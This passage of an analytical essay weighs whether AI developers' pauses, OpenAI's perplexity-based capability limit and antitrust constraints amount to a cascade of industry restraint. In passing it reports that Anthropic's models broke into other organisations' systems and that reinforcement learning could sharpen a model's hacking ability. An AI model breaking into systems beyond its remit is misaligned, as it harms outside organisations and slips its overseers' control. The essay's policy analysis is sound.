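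Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

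OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the correct word at each position i, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. An outside body could calculate this with little compute, but the companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Reinforcement learning could also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might not cover the kind of ability that caused OpenAI's August pause.

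Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules. It gave up nothing on 30 November, although its September pause makes the argument more credible.

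### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

Reports of the announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI mention no comparable delay by any other developer. This is weak evidence that nobody else has slowed down, because a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone. But a secret delay cannot put pressure on rivals, so it would do little to start a cascade.

The head of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed pacing in September. Neither named a date, a measure or a model that his company would hold back. Google has the best opportunity to act on its endorsement and set an example, because its models compete with the strongest ones and it has income from other businesses.

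Meta has been less sympathetic. When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Mark Zuckerberg was arguing that the real danger was AI being concentrated in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). On this view, a slowdown agreed among the leaders could increase that danger. Zuckerberg later signed the White House Accord, but it does not oblige companies to delay anything. His argument gives Meta a respectable reason to refuse to slow down, which makes social pressure less effective.

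Chinese developers have the least reason to respond to pressure from American companies. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead that long. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but does not slow AI development in either country.

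### Competition law

American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they slow down together. Each may delay its own products, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce can be sued. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

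The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors is not enough to support an antitrust conspiracy claim without facts that suggest an agreement. A company that copies its rival's public example has not necessarily agreed to anything, so imitation is a legally safer way for restraint to spread than negotiation. A conditional offer is riskier than a delay like Anthropic's, because a rival that accepts the offer may have made an agreement.

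Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver. Both may be right, since a company doesn't need one to pause its own training or let evaluators in, but would want legal protection before discussing a common limit on capability.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may share accident reports, without giving them cover to fix prices. But customers could still sue, so cautious lawyers might advise companies against discussing the pace of AI development.

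A government can impose a limit itself, which removes the need for companies to agree on one. According to Parekh, in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block both the training and the release of a dangerous model.

### An early cascade or separate decisions

These events could be the start of a cascade in which developers endorse restraint before they practice it. Employees asked for pacing, and within about five months the heads of most leading American developers had endorsed it. Anthropic then accepted a delay even though no accident had prompted it. Public endorsements can also have consequences later, as OpenAI found when researchers compared its evaluator pilot with what Altman had promised.

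Alternatively, two companies with similar problems may have made separate decisions. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay, and its second ended after it had strengthened its security. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year. Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay, but more general alarm after months of such incidents could still have contributed. Neither company gave the other's restraint as its reason for stopping.

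So far, separate decisions explain the pauses better than social pressure does, though social pressure probably explains some of the endorsements. If any company set an example of stopping, it was OpenAI, which paused twice before Anthropic's delay. Anthropic may have learned from those pauses that a leading company could stop for a month and recover.

If a cascade has begun, we can expect a developer with no recent accident to delay a model in early 2027, or adopt a waiting period, and to cite its rivals' restraint when it explains why. We can also expect OpenAI to propose a first limit and someone to check compliance, and Anthropic to lengthen its 14-day wait towards the 60 days it recommends for everyone. Companies that continue at full speed can be expected to start justifying that choice, as American officials did when the United States kept its land mines.

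If the developers made their decisions independently, pauses will continue to follow incidents and end when engineers have fixed the fault. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers will carry on without explaining themselves, and executives will keep endorsing limits that don't specify a number.

Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, and OpenAI expects to pause again after some future problem. Both events are likely, and either explanation could account for them. It would be more informative if Anthropic extended its delay to meet its own security standard, or if OpenAI stopped a training run before anything had gone wrong.
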